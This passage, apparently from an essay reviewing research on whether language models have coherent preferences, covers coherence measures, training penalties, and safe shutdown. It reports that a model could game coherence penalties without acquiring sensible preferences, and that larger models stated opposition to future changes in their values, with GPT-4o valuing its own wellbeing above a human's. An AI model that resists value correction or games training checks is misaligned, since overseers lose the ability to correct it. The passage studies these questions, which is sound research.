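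These figures are weak evidence that roles make models incoherent. The model usually failed GARP even without a specialist role. Wen gives the earlier study's average CCEI as 0.873, while Andrews gives it as above 0.997. A score of 0.13 is also so low that the model may have misunderstood the task. If roles do make models incoherent, though, anyone looking for a model's utility function might need a different one for each role, and might find none for some roles.

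### Training for coherence

Developers could also deliberately try to train models to be coherent. In the first version of his paper, Andrews proposed giving a model many invented bets and budgets during training and penalising it when its answers contradict one another. Nobody would need to decide which answers were right. The penalty could be the largest sure loss from a Dutch book, or the gap between the model's CCEI and 1.

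The penalty for expected utility needs more care. Training changes a model in small steps, so the penalty should fall a little whenever the model's choices improve a little. Echenique, Imai and Saito's measure often stays the same, because it depends only on which payoffs are larger. The August version of Andrews's paper replaces it with a measure that also depends on how much larger they are. For example, the investor who bet on rain in one round and on dry weather in the next bought 4 rain claims and 2 dry ones in the first round, which gives a penalty of 0.5 under the new measure. If she had bought 3.5 and 3 for the same money, the penalty would have been about 0.14.

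Andrews reports no experiments of his own but cites several in which training reduced incoherence. In one, Chandak and colleagues rewarded models for forecasting real events accurately, and the models' forecasts also became more consistent with one another, although nobody had rewarded consistency. This is some of the best evidence for Soares's view, since the models became more coherent as a side effect of becoming better at something useful. But this evidence concerns beliefs, and a system with coherent beliefs can still have incomplete preferences.

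A model could also avoid the penalties without acquiring sensible preferences. For example, a model that always split its budget equally between two goods would pass GARP, even if the goods were medicine and confetti. Penalising a model for giving different answers to the same question might also remove the preferential gaps that Thornley wants to use for safe shutdown. Andrews accepts that the choice of axioms matters, and that weaker ones would allow a wider range of behaviour.

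Ajayi and colleagues think we should encourage coherence, because a system is hard to trust if its choices in one situation are a poor guide to its choices in the next. Thornley's proposal conflicts with this less than it might seem to, since a system could reliably leave its off switch alone and still have no ranking between running and stopping.

### Answers, actions and aims

A model that answers a questionnaire consistently may not act on its answers. Mazeika and colleagues also asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire in a museum. The largest models named their highest-ranked option just over 60 per cent of the time. That is far better than chance if there are many paintings, but their utility functions still don't explain many of the choices.

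Wang and colleagues came closer to testing how models act by making them do the tasks they chose. But each choice was separate from the others, and the researchers stopped the workplace tasks after 300 tokens (roughly 200 words). Neither experiment shows whether a model would keep the same priorities through a long project with setbacks and changes of plan.

Even success on long projects wouldn't show that a model has goals of its own. A model might spend one day finding a customer the cheapest holiday and the next finding another customer the most luxurious one. It would be coherent within each job, but the goals would come from the customers. The prediction that AI systems will resist correction depends on their having goals that they keep when their users or developers want something else.

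Coherent goals can also be bad ones. Mazeika and colleagues calculated from GPT-4o's choices that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Larger models were generally less favourable to gaining power by coercion, but more opposed to future changes in their values. The models were answering hypothetical questions, and Mazeika and colleagues don't claim that they actively resisted any change. But if training made GPT-4o's preferences more consistent without otherwise changing them, the model would make the same bad trades more reliably.
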